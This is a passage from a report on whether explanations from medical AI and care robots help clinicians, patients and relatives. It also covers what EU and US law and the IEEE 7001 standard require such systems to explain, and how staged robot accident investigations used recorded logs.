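Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2025), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed clinicians about their hopes and concerns before testing any particular tool. The clinicians were generally positive about AI but worried about how it would fit into their work and affect their relations with patients. Röber and colleagues identify training as crucial to AI's success. Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, cite surveys in which physicians wanted to know where a model is meant to work, what its result implies for the patient in front of them, and how uncertain it is. In another study they cite, doctors wanted a richer explanation when the model disagreed with them.

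The table sets these wishes beside results from the studies that Jackson and colleagues and Ud Din and colleagues reviewed.

| What clinicians want | What happened in tests |
|---|---|
| Reasons specific to this patient | Explanations of a single decision worked better than general descriptions of the model |
| A statement of uncertainty | Diagnoses improved in one study, but clinicians did worse when the AI reported high certainty |
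| Training in AI | Teaching did not change trust, and knowing more about AI did not improve decisions |
| Richer explanations | More detail lowered accuracy in the breast cancer study |
| A tool that fits their work | Emergency physicians who received predictions and heat maps on shift did not change their diagnoses |

Only the wish for patient-specific reasons has clear support, and that support comes from just two studies. The clinicians may still be right about the rest. Knowing more about AI in general is different from practising on a particular tool's mistakes, and doctors had asked for detailed explanations to be kept for disagreements, which the breast cancer study did not do. Interviews can establish what would make clinicians willing to use a tool, which is necessary for it to have any effect. But doctors can report only the influences they notice, so interviews can't establish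 which explanation will stop a tired doctor from accepting a wrong answer.

The gap between approval and benefit also appears within single studies. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians who diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs found the tool's support useful, especially when it agreed with their reasoning, but it had little effect on how well they diagnosed.

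### Patients and the public

Patients have less medical knowledge than clinicians for judging a persuasive explanation. The study by Xu and colleagues is unusual because it tested physicians and the public on the same kind of task. The title of its journal version, which Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) dates to August 2026, includes the phrase "divergent impacts". Lead author Orson Xu said in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner", and that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it.

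The usual way to tailor an explanation for patients is to put a clinician's explanation into plainer words. This makes the reasons easier to follow, but it doesn't give patients a way to judge them. A physician who reads that a mole is suspicious because of its irregular border can look at the border and disagree. Most patients can look at it too, but they don't know how irregular the border of a harmless mole can be.

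Members of the public in this experiment judged skin conditions rather than making decisions about their own treatment. For consent, the relevant outcome is whether patients understand what they are agreeing to and choose in line with what matters to them. Research on ordinary medical decisions gives some grounds for optimism. A 2024 Cochrane review by Dawn Stacey and colleagues covered 209 trials of decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options with their benefits and harms. People who used them scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on tests of knowledge. A 2004 review by James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel of ways to explain medical research to participants found that more one-to-one conversation seemed to work best, while videos and improved forms often achieved little.

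Both findings suggest that plain explanations can help patients, particularly when they can ask questions. But a decision aid describes the options still open to the patient and their measured risks, while an explanation of an AI recommendation describes how a machine reached one answer, which may be much less useful for making a choice. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues report survey findings that patients are more satisfied and trusting when an explanation refers to their own case. These findings don't show that consent improves, and given the results on citations, the added trust may be a reason for concern.

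Patients need different information again to object to a decision. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues draw on the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who think that patients should be able to contest a decision made with the help of AI. To do so, patients need to know which of their data the system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs and how large a part it played in the decision. They need to know the system's role first, because they cannot contest a machine's decision if they believe a doctor made it.

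Patients know facts about themselves that experts may not. The woman in Room 102 can't assess a Bluetooth signal, but if the robot tells her that it stayed silent because a nurse was with her, she can reply that nobody was. To study when patients object, researchers could give them a recommendation based on a wrong entry in their record, such as a drug they stopped taking last year, and vary whether the explanation mentions it. They would then count how many patients object to these recommendations and how many object to correct ones. A short explanation that includes a fact the patient can check might do better than a long one that describes the model.

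### Explanation or validation

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* that leaving explanation out threatens core values of medicine, including patients' autonomy. They think that for a patient to consent to a treatment based on an AI's advice, the doctor should at least be able to say what information the system uses, what it does and produces, and how it learned from examples. On this view, hospitals should not give up explanations in favor of testing, even if explanations do little for accuracy.

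Amann and colleagues compare medical AI with laboratory tests. Doctors know in general how a blood test works and use its result, even though they can't explain why one sample gave a particular number. AI software, by contrast, can often show which features mattered for an individual prediction. The researchers think doctors could use this to spot a prediction that is likely to be false, for instance when a patient is unlike the people the system learned from. In risky uses, they consider explanations of individual predictions a safeguard that patients will regularly need.

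Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam took the opposite view in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They argued that existing methods are unlikely to show a doctor whether to believe a particular prediction. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the prediction but not which feature in that part mattered, so doctors assume it was the one they would have looked for. If the coloured area contains a shadow on the lung, they assume that the model detected the shadow. Ghassemi and colleagues still saw a use for explanations in developing and auditing models. To protect patients, they would rely on thorough validation, which tests how well a system performs on patients from different places and groups.

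Jabbour's results, published two years later, support Ghassemi on the narrow question of whether explanations protect against faulty models. Clinicians received the kind of individual explanation that Amann and colleagues describe, for models with faults it should reveal, and still made many more mistakes. In Xu's study, which Ghassemi co-authored, physicians did not benefit measurably from a language model's explanations.

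Validation can also fail. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital that seemed excellent at finding high-risk patients from X-rays but performed far worse elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine the hospital used for its intensive care patients. Tests at a second hospital exposed the problem, as Ghassemi and colleagues would expect, but explanations could have shown the developers the cause earlier.

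Validation is less likely to catch the error in a case retold by Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients did die less often in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent them home. More data from hospitals that treated asthma patients the same way would have confirmed the model's accuracy without exposing the problem. Somebody had to see the rule and know why it was wrong. A trial of doctors following the model might also have revealed the error, but only by putting patients at risk.

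Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues take a position in between, asking for explanations that are sufficient for the clinical situation rather than complete. In support, they cite general anaesthesia, which doctors used for many years without knowing exactly how it causes unconsciousness, because they understood its risks and benefits. They also give the example of a program that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles as long as the photographs are good. A doctor who knows that the program needs good photographs can disregard its result for a blurred one, and would gain nothing from the mathematics behind it.

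The two sides partly answer different questions. Whether a patient is owed an explanation doesn't depend on whether it makes her doctor more accurate, just as her right to see her records doesn't. But a hospital that gives explanations because it owes them can't count them as a safety measure until it has tested whether they improve safety. Even Amann and colleagues limit the duty to explain, since they accept performance alone as sufficient where no explanation is possible. In Room 102, validation would have found the flaw in the alarm rule only if someone had thought to test it with a nurse on the other side of the wall. Reading the rule aloud to a few night nurses might have been a quicker way to identify that case.

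### When the robot has already acted

Clinicians in these experiments considered advice and then decided. Some care robots also leave the decision to a clinician, such as a robot that proposes a new exercise and waits for a therapist to approve it. The therapist could overrely on the robot's reasons just as the physicians overrelied on citations, so the same remedies are worth trying. For example, the therapist could choose the next exercise before seeing the robot's choice.

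A patrol robot that withholds an alarm does so without a nurse's approval. By the time the nurse reads its explanation, she can't accept or reject the decision, so a measure such as "share of wrong advice followed" no longer applies. She can still decide whether to look in on the other rooms herself, change a setting or report a fault. Overreliance would therefore show up in her later behaviour, as rooms she didn't check because the explanation had reassured her. Researchers could count those rooms, but they would have to follow her for the rest of the shift.

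The nurse also has different evidence from the clinicians in Jabbour's study, who could compare the AI's answer with an X-ray and a description of the patient's symptoms. When a robot raises an alarm, her evidence is better because she can walk into the room and look. When it doesn't, she has no reason to look, and the Room 102 robot kept no picture for her to examine later. False alarms are therefore probably easier to catch than wrong diagnoses, but events the robot misses are probably harder to catch.

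In *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that people may act on exercise advice from software within minutes, before any professional has seen it. They propose sorting recommendations in advance into those that the software can release with standard safeguards, those that a professional should confirm, and those that should trigger a referral. This would allow for human judgement before patients act on the advice, but they have not yet tested the scheme.

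A hospital could sort a robot's decisions in the same way. The robot could take another corridor without approval, but should wait for a therapist before moving a patient's weak arm further than it did the day before. Before suppressing an alarm, it could send the nurse a quiet message such as "Room 102: patient standing, your phone is nearby. Are you with her?" The robot would then be advising the nurse instead of making a hidden decision, and the nurse would get the explanation before a fall. But nurses would also get more messages on busy nights, and after enough of them might start tapping "yes" without reading.

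Nurses may respond to explanations differently from doctors. Only three of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed recruited nurses, and the review excluded studies of people without clinical training. Nursing assistants did much of the work with the robot at El Carme, and at home a daughter or husband may be the only person there to question it. Xu's results from members of the public may be a better guide to how assistants and relatives will respond than results from physicians. That is a reason to give them facts they can check themselves before reasons that merely sound medical.

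## What laws and standards require care robots to explain, and to whom

Lawmakers had credit scores, medical devices and factory machines in mind when they wrote most of the rules that could entitle someone to an explanation. Several of these rules can therefore apply to the same care robot, but they may still entitle the woman in Room 102 to very little explanation.

### How the AI Act classifies a care robot

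The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. It is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that the safety laws listed in Annex I require an outside body to assess.

Annex I of the AI Act lists both medical devices and machinery, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, now treats them differently. It came into force on 27 July 2026 (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and the Council, 2026). The Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices, as Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify such devices, notes. They no longer apply directly to machinery, so the European Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

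*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* (2026) reproduces the list of what the Commission must carry over. The list includes the Act's rules on logging, information for users and human oversight, but not Article 26, which sets out what a hospital must do when it uses a high-risk system.

The patrol robot might not be high-risk. Whether it is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer declares, and helping staff notice patients out of bed may not count as a medical purpose. As a machine, it would need an outside assessment only in certain cases, such as when self-learning software performs a safety function. If no safety law requires an outside assessment and Annex III doesn't list the robot's use, the manufacturer has none of the high-risk duties.

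### What the hospital and its nurses are owed

Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the manufacturer of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation using it, to interpret its output. In Room 102, the deployer is the hospital. The manufacturer must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that cover foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health. A manufacturer can easily foresee a nurse working on the other side of a wall, so the manual for a high-risk patrol robot would have to warn the hospital about this.

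Article 13 has weaker requirements for explaining single decisions. The instructions must describe the robot's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A manufacturer whose robot can't provide such information could apparently leave this description out, as long as the hospital can interpret the output in some other way.

Article 14, also in the Commission's text, concerns the people who oversee the robot, probably the nurses on a night shift. The manufacturer must enable them to understand the robot's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises this approach for relying mainly on the manufacturer to raise awareness, although a system's design and the setting where people use it also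 cause the bias.

A nurse can't override a robot's decision to withhold an alarm if she doesn't know about it, so real oversight would require training on the alarm rule or a message about each withheld alarm.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, including those that help to identify risks. The Act also requires the manufacturer and the hospital to each keep the logs they control for at least six months. A withheld alarm seems to belong in the log because it can leave a patient in danger. However, Article 12 does not list the events a care robot must record, and a manufacturer might argue that only alarms that sound are events. The article also does not give nurses or patients a right to read the log.

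The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closest to requiring a robot to explain its decisions. Where relevant, a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, including "what it is going to do and why". Operators are the people who run, move, clean or repair the machine, so the term covers nurses and technicians but not patients. This requirement wouldn't have helped in Room 102, because the robot's alarm rule was fixed rather than self-evolving and its silence was hardly a planned action.

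### Why Article 86 rarely reaches a patient

Article 86 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

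The right under Article 86 covers only some of the systems listed in Annex III. A patient therefore has no such right if the robot is high-risk solely as a medical device or a machine, however badly its decision affects her.

Some care robots could still come under Annex III. The annex covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, so a resident might have a right to an explanation if a care home moved her to another unit because a companion robot had classified her as distressed. It also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers. If a manufacturer sold the patrol robot partly to rate nurses by the location of their phones, and the hospital disciplined the nurse in Room 103 because of her rating, she could ask for an explanation under Article 86. The patient with the broken wrist could ask for one only if another listed use covered the decision about her.

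Article 50 creates a simpler duty to residents. The maker of a robot that talks with people must ensure they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This disclosure doesn't explain why the robot acted as it did, but people who believe a human is speaking through the robot are unlikely to ask about its software.

### Dates and older robots

The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The dates below come from its text, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the liability and machinery laws.

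| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Act: telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| New Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk medical devices and other Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements carried over into the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

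The Omnibus left the start date of Article 86 at 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so probably no one can use the article's right to an explanation before then.

If a manufacturer sells one unit of a high-risk medical robot before 2 August 2028, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the AI Act's new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Manufacturers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A private care home could therefore buy a new robot in 2031 that the AI Act doesn't require to keep a log.

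The rules for medical devices may also change again. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where the AI Act's requirements can be limited because another product law gives equal protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD told RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, that the AI requirements would in effect move into the device regulations. This would probably preserve much of what manufacturers owe hospitals, but it would not give patients a right to an explanation, which they currently lack.

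### What an intelligible explanation must contain

Patients may have a stronger right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Court of Justice of the EU explained what this right involves in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. The credit company, Dun & Bradstreet, disclosed little about its method, calling it a trade secret. The information it gave her suggested her credit was very good.

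The customer relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court held that this is a genuine right to an explanation, meant mainly to let people give their view of the decision and contest it. The company must explain, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.

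The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. Even if the company's method is complicated, the person must be able to understand which of their data it used. For credit scores, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result.

This is close to what Miller calls a contrastive explanation. The Court requires explanations to be faithful as well as comprehensible, so they must describe the procedure the company actually used. Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain data equal weight, but that account didn't fit the refusal. The Court held that if the actual assessment had a different result, the company must explain the difference. A fluent but invented explanation of why a robot stayed silent would fail the same test.

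If Article 15 covers the decision in Room 102, an adequate explanation could be quite short:

"The robot used its estimates that you were standing and alone in the picture, and that a nurse's phone was three metres away. If the phone had been much further away, the robot would have called someone."

The explanation discloses roughly where a nurse was, which is her personal data. If the hospital withholds this detail from the patient, the Court's ruling requires it to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. The same applies to trade secrets, so the manufacturer can't block every request by declaring its alarm rule confidential. The patient still might not see everything the authority or court sees.

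### When a robot's decision comes under the GDPR

The right that the Court explained applies to decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, meaning decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. A robot usually makes no decision about a person when it turns back from a blocked corridor, but it arguably does when it classifies a patient as safe enough to leave alone.

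The patient's best argument is that the software withheld the alarm without human review, and that a frail patient's safety depended on the result. The hospital could reply that not raising an alarm isn't a decision, or that the robot only supplements the nurse's rounds. It could also say that a withheld alarm usually has no serious effect, even though this one did. Neither side is obviously right, and the credit rulings don't resolve the question.

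A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a human has a nominal role in it. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the Court held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when dealing with the person. By analogy, a robot's ranking of patients by urgency might count as an automated decision if the nurse almost always follows it, but probably wouldn't if she regularly examines the patients and changes the order.

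Article 22 also prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, and even then it restricts the use of health data in them. To use that data, the hospital would usually need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A hospital therefore has good reason to deny that its robot makes such decisions, and its lawyers may resist giving an explanation that would amount to admitting it does.

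Even if the hospital is right about Article 22, the patient can normally ask for a copy of the data about her, including the time, the room and the label "standing". She wouldn't necessarily learn what rule the robot applied to that data.

Article 86 could in principle fill some of this gap, because it covers decisions that people make with an AI's help. But the research programme AlgoSoc notes that it applies only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation, and only to the uses in Annex III. If a therapist uses a robot's assessment to end a patient's exercise programme, Article 22 may not cover the decision because the therapist really made it, and Article 86 may not cover it because the robot is only a medical device, a category Annex III does not list.

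### Evidence after an injury

An injured patient who sues may get more information than one who only asks. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

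The directive makes this easier by letting a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets, once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable way if the cost and effort are proportionate. For Room 102, the manufacturer might have to produce the alarm rule, the reason for treating a phone's distance as a sign that a nurse was present, and the results of any tests near walls.

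Courts must also presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

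The last presumption helps a claimant more against an opaque model than against the robot in Room 102. The robot's rule is simple enough for a court to understand, and the robot followed it exactly, so "obvious malfunction" may not apply either. The claimant would instead argue that people are entitled to expect a safer rule. She would also have to show that an alarm would probably have prevented the fall, which seems easier to prove because the nurse was next door and had twenty minutes.

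The disclosure rule applies to the defendant, usually the manufacturer or importer rather than a hospital that used the robot. If only the hospital has the log, the patient must rely on national court procedure or her data rights to get it. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence as well, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Robots placed on the market before the December date are still covered by the 1985 liability law, which lacks these disclosure rules.

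### American software that a clinician can review

In the United States, federal law encourages some manufacturers to explain their software by exempting them from device regulation if they do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a guidance document that it revised in January 2026. Software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

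- It doesn't analyse medical images, or patterns and signals from measuring devices.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs, and explain its logic in plain language. The software should also flag missing or unusual patient data. The 2026 revision relaxed one point, so the FDA generally won't enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

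Software that suggests a patient's next exercise from scores a therapist has entered might qualify for this exemption. The patrol robot almost certainly wouldn't, because it analyses camera images and its alarms call for a quick response that leaves little time for review. Software that advises patients or family caregivers doesn't qualify either, even if it explains its advice clearly.

The guidance does not give clinicians a right to an explanation. A manufacturer can choose not to provide one and follow the device rules instead. Even when the software meets the last condition, the clinician only has an opportunity to check its advice. Experiments suggest that physicians often accept wrong advice when it comes with supporting citations.

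### The five audiences of IEEE 7001

Unlike these laws, IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out detailed levels of explanation for different audiences. *IEEE P7001* (2021), by Alan Winfield and colleagues, describes a draft of the standard and defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's actions, in a form that suits the recipient. This definition includes both faithfulness and comprehensibility.

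The standard has a separate transparency scale, from 0 (none) to 5, for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A designer can set a target for each group before building a robot, and an assessor can later check whether the robot meets it. Targets can differ between robots, since a toy and a surgical robot need different records.

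The draft's levels for users are the most relevant to a nurse or patient. The last column applies them to Room 102, assuming the invented robot has the same training and app as the one at El Carme.

| Level | What the user gets | Room 102 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information about how the system behaves, with example situations | Probably, but it would need an example with a nurse next door |
| 2 | The same kind of information in interactive form | Possibly, depending on the tutorial |
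| 3 | A short explanation, on request, of what the system has just done | Only after an alarm |
| 4 | An answer, on request, about what it would do in a given situation | No |
| 5 | Continuous explanations adapted to the user's needs and situation | No |

Level 3 would help less than it appears to. The robot had left the room twenty minutes before the nurse found the patient, so if she asked why it had just done that, it could easily explain a more recent decision it had made in a different room. She needs to be able to ask about a particular room and time.

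Level 4 is more promising. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a care robot whose user could ask what it would do if she fell or forgot her medicine. The answers would help her predict its behaviour. But if the patient in Room 102 asked what would happen if she got up alone at night, "I would call a nurse" would be misleading and dangerous without the exception for when a nurse's phone is nearby. An assessor who checked only whether the robot could answer such questions might assign the same level whether or not the answer included the exception, so someone also has to compare the answers with the alarm rule.

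The other groups need evidence that would be of little use to the patient. A bystander mainly needs to know that the robot is autonomous and what data it collects. A certifier needs details of its design and testing, which for this robot should include a test with a nurse behind a wall. Investigators need recordings, which at the higher levels of their scale should cover the robot's sensor data, movements, decisions and reasons. The log from Room 102 would explain the reasons fairly well, but an event recorder that also kept the image would let an investigator check the posture label. Lawyers and expert witnesses need records of how the manufacturer designed and managed the system, including who approved the three-metre rule and what they knew about walls.

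No EU or US law generally requires care robots to meet IEEE 7001. A hospital could still require minimum levels from the standard in its purchase contract, which might give its nurses better explanations than waiting until 2028 for the AI Act. The contract should name the situations that the explanations must cover, including withheld alarms, because a robot can reach a high level by answering easier questions.

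### Relatives and the remaining gaps

Family caregivers do much of the work of supervising a robot at home, but the law gives them few rights of their own.

Taylor Wessing notes that the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system for a "personal non-professional activity". Article 13 therefore does not protect a daughter who runs her mother's robot, although she will probably get the same manual as a deployer. If a care agency supplies the robot and sends staff to the home, the agency is the deployer, and the daughter depends on what it chooses to pass on.

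Under the GDPR, the right to an explanation belongs to the person whom the decision concerns. A daughter caring for her mother can use it on her mother's behalf if the mother authorises her or national law makes her the mother's representative. Otherwise she can ask only about data on herself, such as recordings of her own voice. This protects the mother's privacy, but it can leave the daughter without information she needs to keep her mother safe.

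| Audience | What they are entitled to | Source | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, care home or care agency | Instructions, known risks, and help with interpreting output and logs | AI Act, Articles 12 and 13 | Only for high-risk robots; many older models are exempt |
| Nurses and paid caregivers | The means to understand, override and stop the robot, if they oversee it | AI Act, Article 14; Machinery Regulation | No clear right to an explanation of a withheld alarm |
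| Doctors and therapists | In the EU, the same as other staff who oversee the robot; in the US, a reviewable basis for some software's advice | AI Act, Article 14; FDA guidance | The US manufacturer can choose device regulation instead |
| Patients and residents | A copy of their data, and an explanation of some fully automated decisions | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Unclear whether a withheld alarm counts; Article 86 usually doesn't apply |
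| Family caregivers | Usually only what they can request on the patient's behalf | GDPR | No general right of their own, even if they supervise the robot every day |
| Technicians | Comprehensible information about planned actions, if they maintain the robot | Machinery Regulation | Only for machines with self-evolving behaviour; no general right to the code |
| Accident investigators | Whatever logs and documents their legal powers allow them to demand | AI Act; national law | The logs may be gone after six months; IEEE 7001 is voluntary |
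| Injured people and their lawyers | Relevant evidence from the manufacturer, in understandable form if the court orders it | Product Liability Directive | Requires a plausible claim; doesn't normally reach the hospital |

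## Evidence on whether explanations help hold anyone accountable

Suppose the daughter of the woman in Room 102 receives, on her mother's behalf, a clear and faithful explanation of why the robot didn't raise the alarm. Nobody has yet been held accountable for the failure.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, who may be a person or an organisation, and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about EU governance, but his definition also applies to a hospital ward.

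| Element | What it could be after the fall in Room 102 |
|---|---|
| Actor | The manufacturer that wrote the alarm rule, or the hospital that accepted it |
| Forum | A complaints panel, a regulator or a court |
| Information | What the robot measured, what rule it applied and why someone chose that rule |
| Debate | The forum asks why nobody tested the rule near a wall |
| Judgement | The forum decides whether that was acceptable |
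| Consequences | A new rule, compensation, a fine or bad publicity |

The robot's explanation supplies only part of the information needed to hold someone accountable. "Your phone was three metres away" explains why the robot stayed silent, but only the people who chose that rule can justify it. The robot can't be held accountable in their place because it has no money, licence or reputation to lose.

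Bovens requires that consequences be possible, because this separates being held to account from merely providing information. The consequences can be informal, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who exposes bad management usually leaves it to parliament to act. Bovens also says that transparency is not enough for accountability, since it doesn't guarantee that any particular forum will examine what an organisation discloses. A hospital's robot could therefore explain every decision without the hospital holding anyone to account.

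### An invented fall at home

The most direct evidence comes from RoboTIPS, a British research project that ran from March 2019 to February 2024, according to UWE Bristol's *RoboTIPS Responsible Robots for the Digital Economy*. The project developed an "ethical black box", a recorder for robots, modelled on aircraft flight recorders, and staged accidents to see how investigators would use it.

In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) first worked out the method using a fictional case. An older woman called Rose falls from a chair in her kitchen. Her robot is supposed to call for help if she falls, but a neighbour finds her on the floor, and the paramedic sees the robot wandering about. The robot's recorder holds 24 hours of timestamped data: the positions of the robot and the people in the flat, the robot's actions, and samples of its other inputs and outputs.

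The investigators combine this data with interviews in a "why-because graph", which links each event to its causes. To test a link, they ask whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. The graph shows that every way of raising the alarm had failed:

- Rose was too weak for the robot to hear her from more than two metres away.
- The robot's own sensors were giving wrong data, almost certainly because the cleaner regularly wiped it with disinfectant.
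- Data from sensors around the flat reached the robot through a home hub, and that connection kept failing.
- Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, which depended on the same hub.

Even if the robot had detected the fall, it couldn't have called anyone without the hub. It had detected the lost connection and asked for help aloud several times, but Rose didn't understand the problem. The robot had reported its fault accurately, but to someone who couldn't do anything about it. The investigators recommend that it send such messages to a maintenance engineer instead.

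The case shows how the recorder and the interviews could complement each other, because the recorder holds the faulty sensor data but only the cleaner mentions the disinfectant. However, Winfield and colleagues invented both the accident and the evidence, so the case can't show how well the method works.

Accident investigators try to prevent future accidents and deliberately avoid holding anyone accountable. In aviation, nobody may use the information from a major investigation to punish individuals or pursue legal claims, which encourages staff to speak openly. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, set up in 2023, works on a similar principle. A patient who wants someone to face consequences therefore needs a separate process, which may not have access to what staff told the investigators.

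Winfield and colleagues suggest that the investigating team include a manager from the place where the accident happened and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. Both would know things that outsiders don't. But they might work for the organisations that have to answer for the accident, so a forum that judges conduct would need to call them as witnesses rather than include them as members.

### Staging the accident with a real robot

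RoboTIPS first rehearsed Rose's accident in April 2022. Five colleagues from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played the victim, the neighbour, the paramedic, the cleaner and the manager of the housing complex. All five were men, so Rose became Ross. Only the man playing Ross knew the whole story. A humanoid robot called Pepper moved around the flat while the neighbour discovered the accident.

Two Oxford researchers, who had not been told what had happened, then investigated. They inspected the robot and the scene, questioned Ross and the witnesses, and examined the recorder's data. Winfield (2022) reports in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* that they correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, although the testimony was not always reliable. He left out the details because the team wanted to stage the same accident again without giving the answer away.

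The full trial followed in July 2022, with five volunteers and two investigators expert in accident investigation and robot safety. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that the investigators again deduced the robot's role correctly. The team announced a full report in an open-access journal, but in January 2026 the project's page of *publications and useful links* listed no article on the trial. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the investigators got wrong at first, what they couldn't establish, or whether the recorder's data or the witnesses' accounts decided their conclusion.

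In June 2023, the team staged an investigation into a girl's distress over a robotic dog that a software virus had altered. They did not act out the incident itself, partly for ethical reasons. The investigators again found the cause by combining testimony with the recorder's data.

All three trials succeeded, but the first two involved much the same accident, and the published accounts mention no investigators who worked without the recorder, so the interviews alone might have been enough. The investigators also worked from recorded data, so the trials tested a log rather than the kind of tailored explanation a nurse or patient would receive.

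### What a log settled and what it left open

The project's exoskeleton trial, in February 2024, is much better documented. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated accident in which a warehouse worker called Paul lifts boxes wearing a powered arm suit designed for rehabilitation. Five students played Paul, his colleague Mike, a supervisor, a senior manager and a paramedic, and a researcher played the manufacturer's expert.

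Paul and Mike argue, and Mike falls during a scuffle and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the suit's strength to push him, but Paul denies it. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and keeps lifting alone. A box falls on his face and knocks him out. He says the suit stopped responding, but the manager thinks he was upset and made a wrong movement.

The recorder was meant to store twelve values every second: electrical signals from four arm muscles, the suit's two resulting decisions to move an elbow, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. On the day of the trial, a fault stopped it from recording the muscle signals.

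The investigators couldn't determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms at the time, which counted in Paul's favour, but they were not confident without the muscle signals. They were much more confident about the falling box. All the recorded values had dropped to zero, so they concluded that the suit had lost power.

Without the log, Paul's employer could easily have accepted the manager's version. A record can therefore protect the person using the machine. The investigators still criticised Paul for continuing to work without a supervisor, and he had broken the company's rules.

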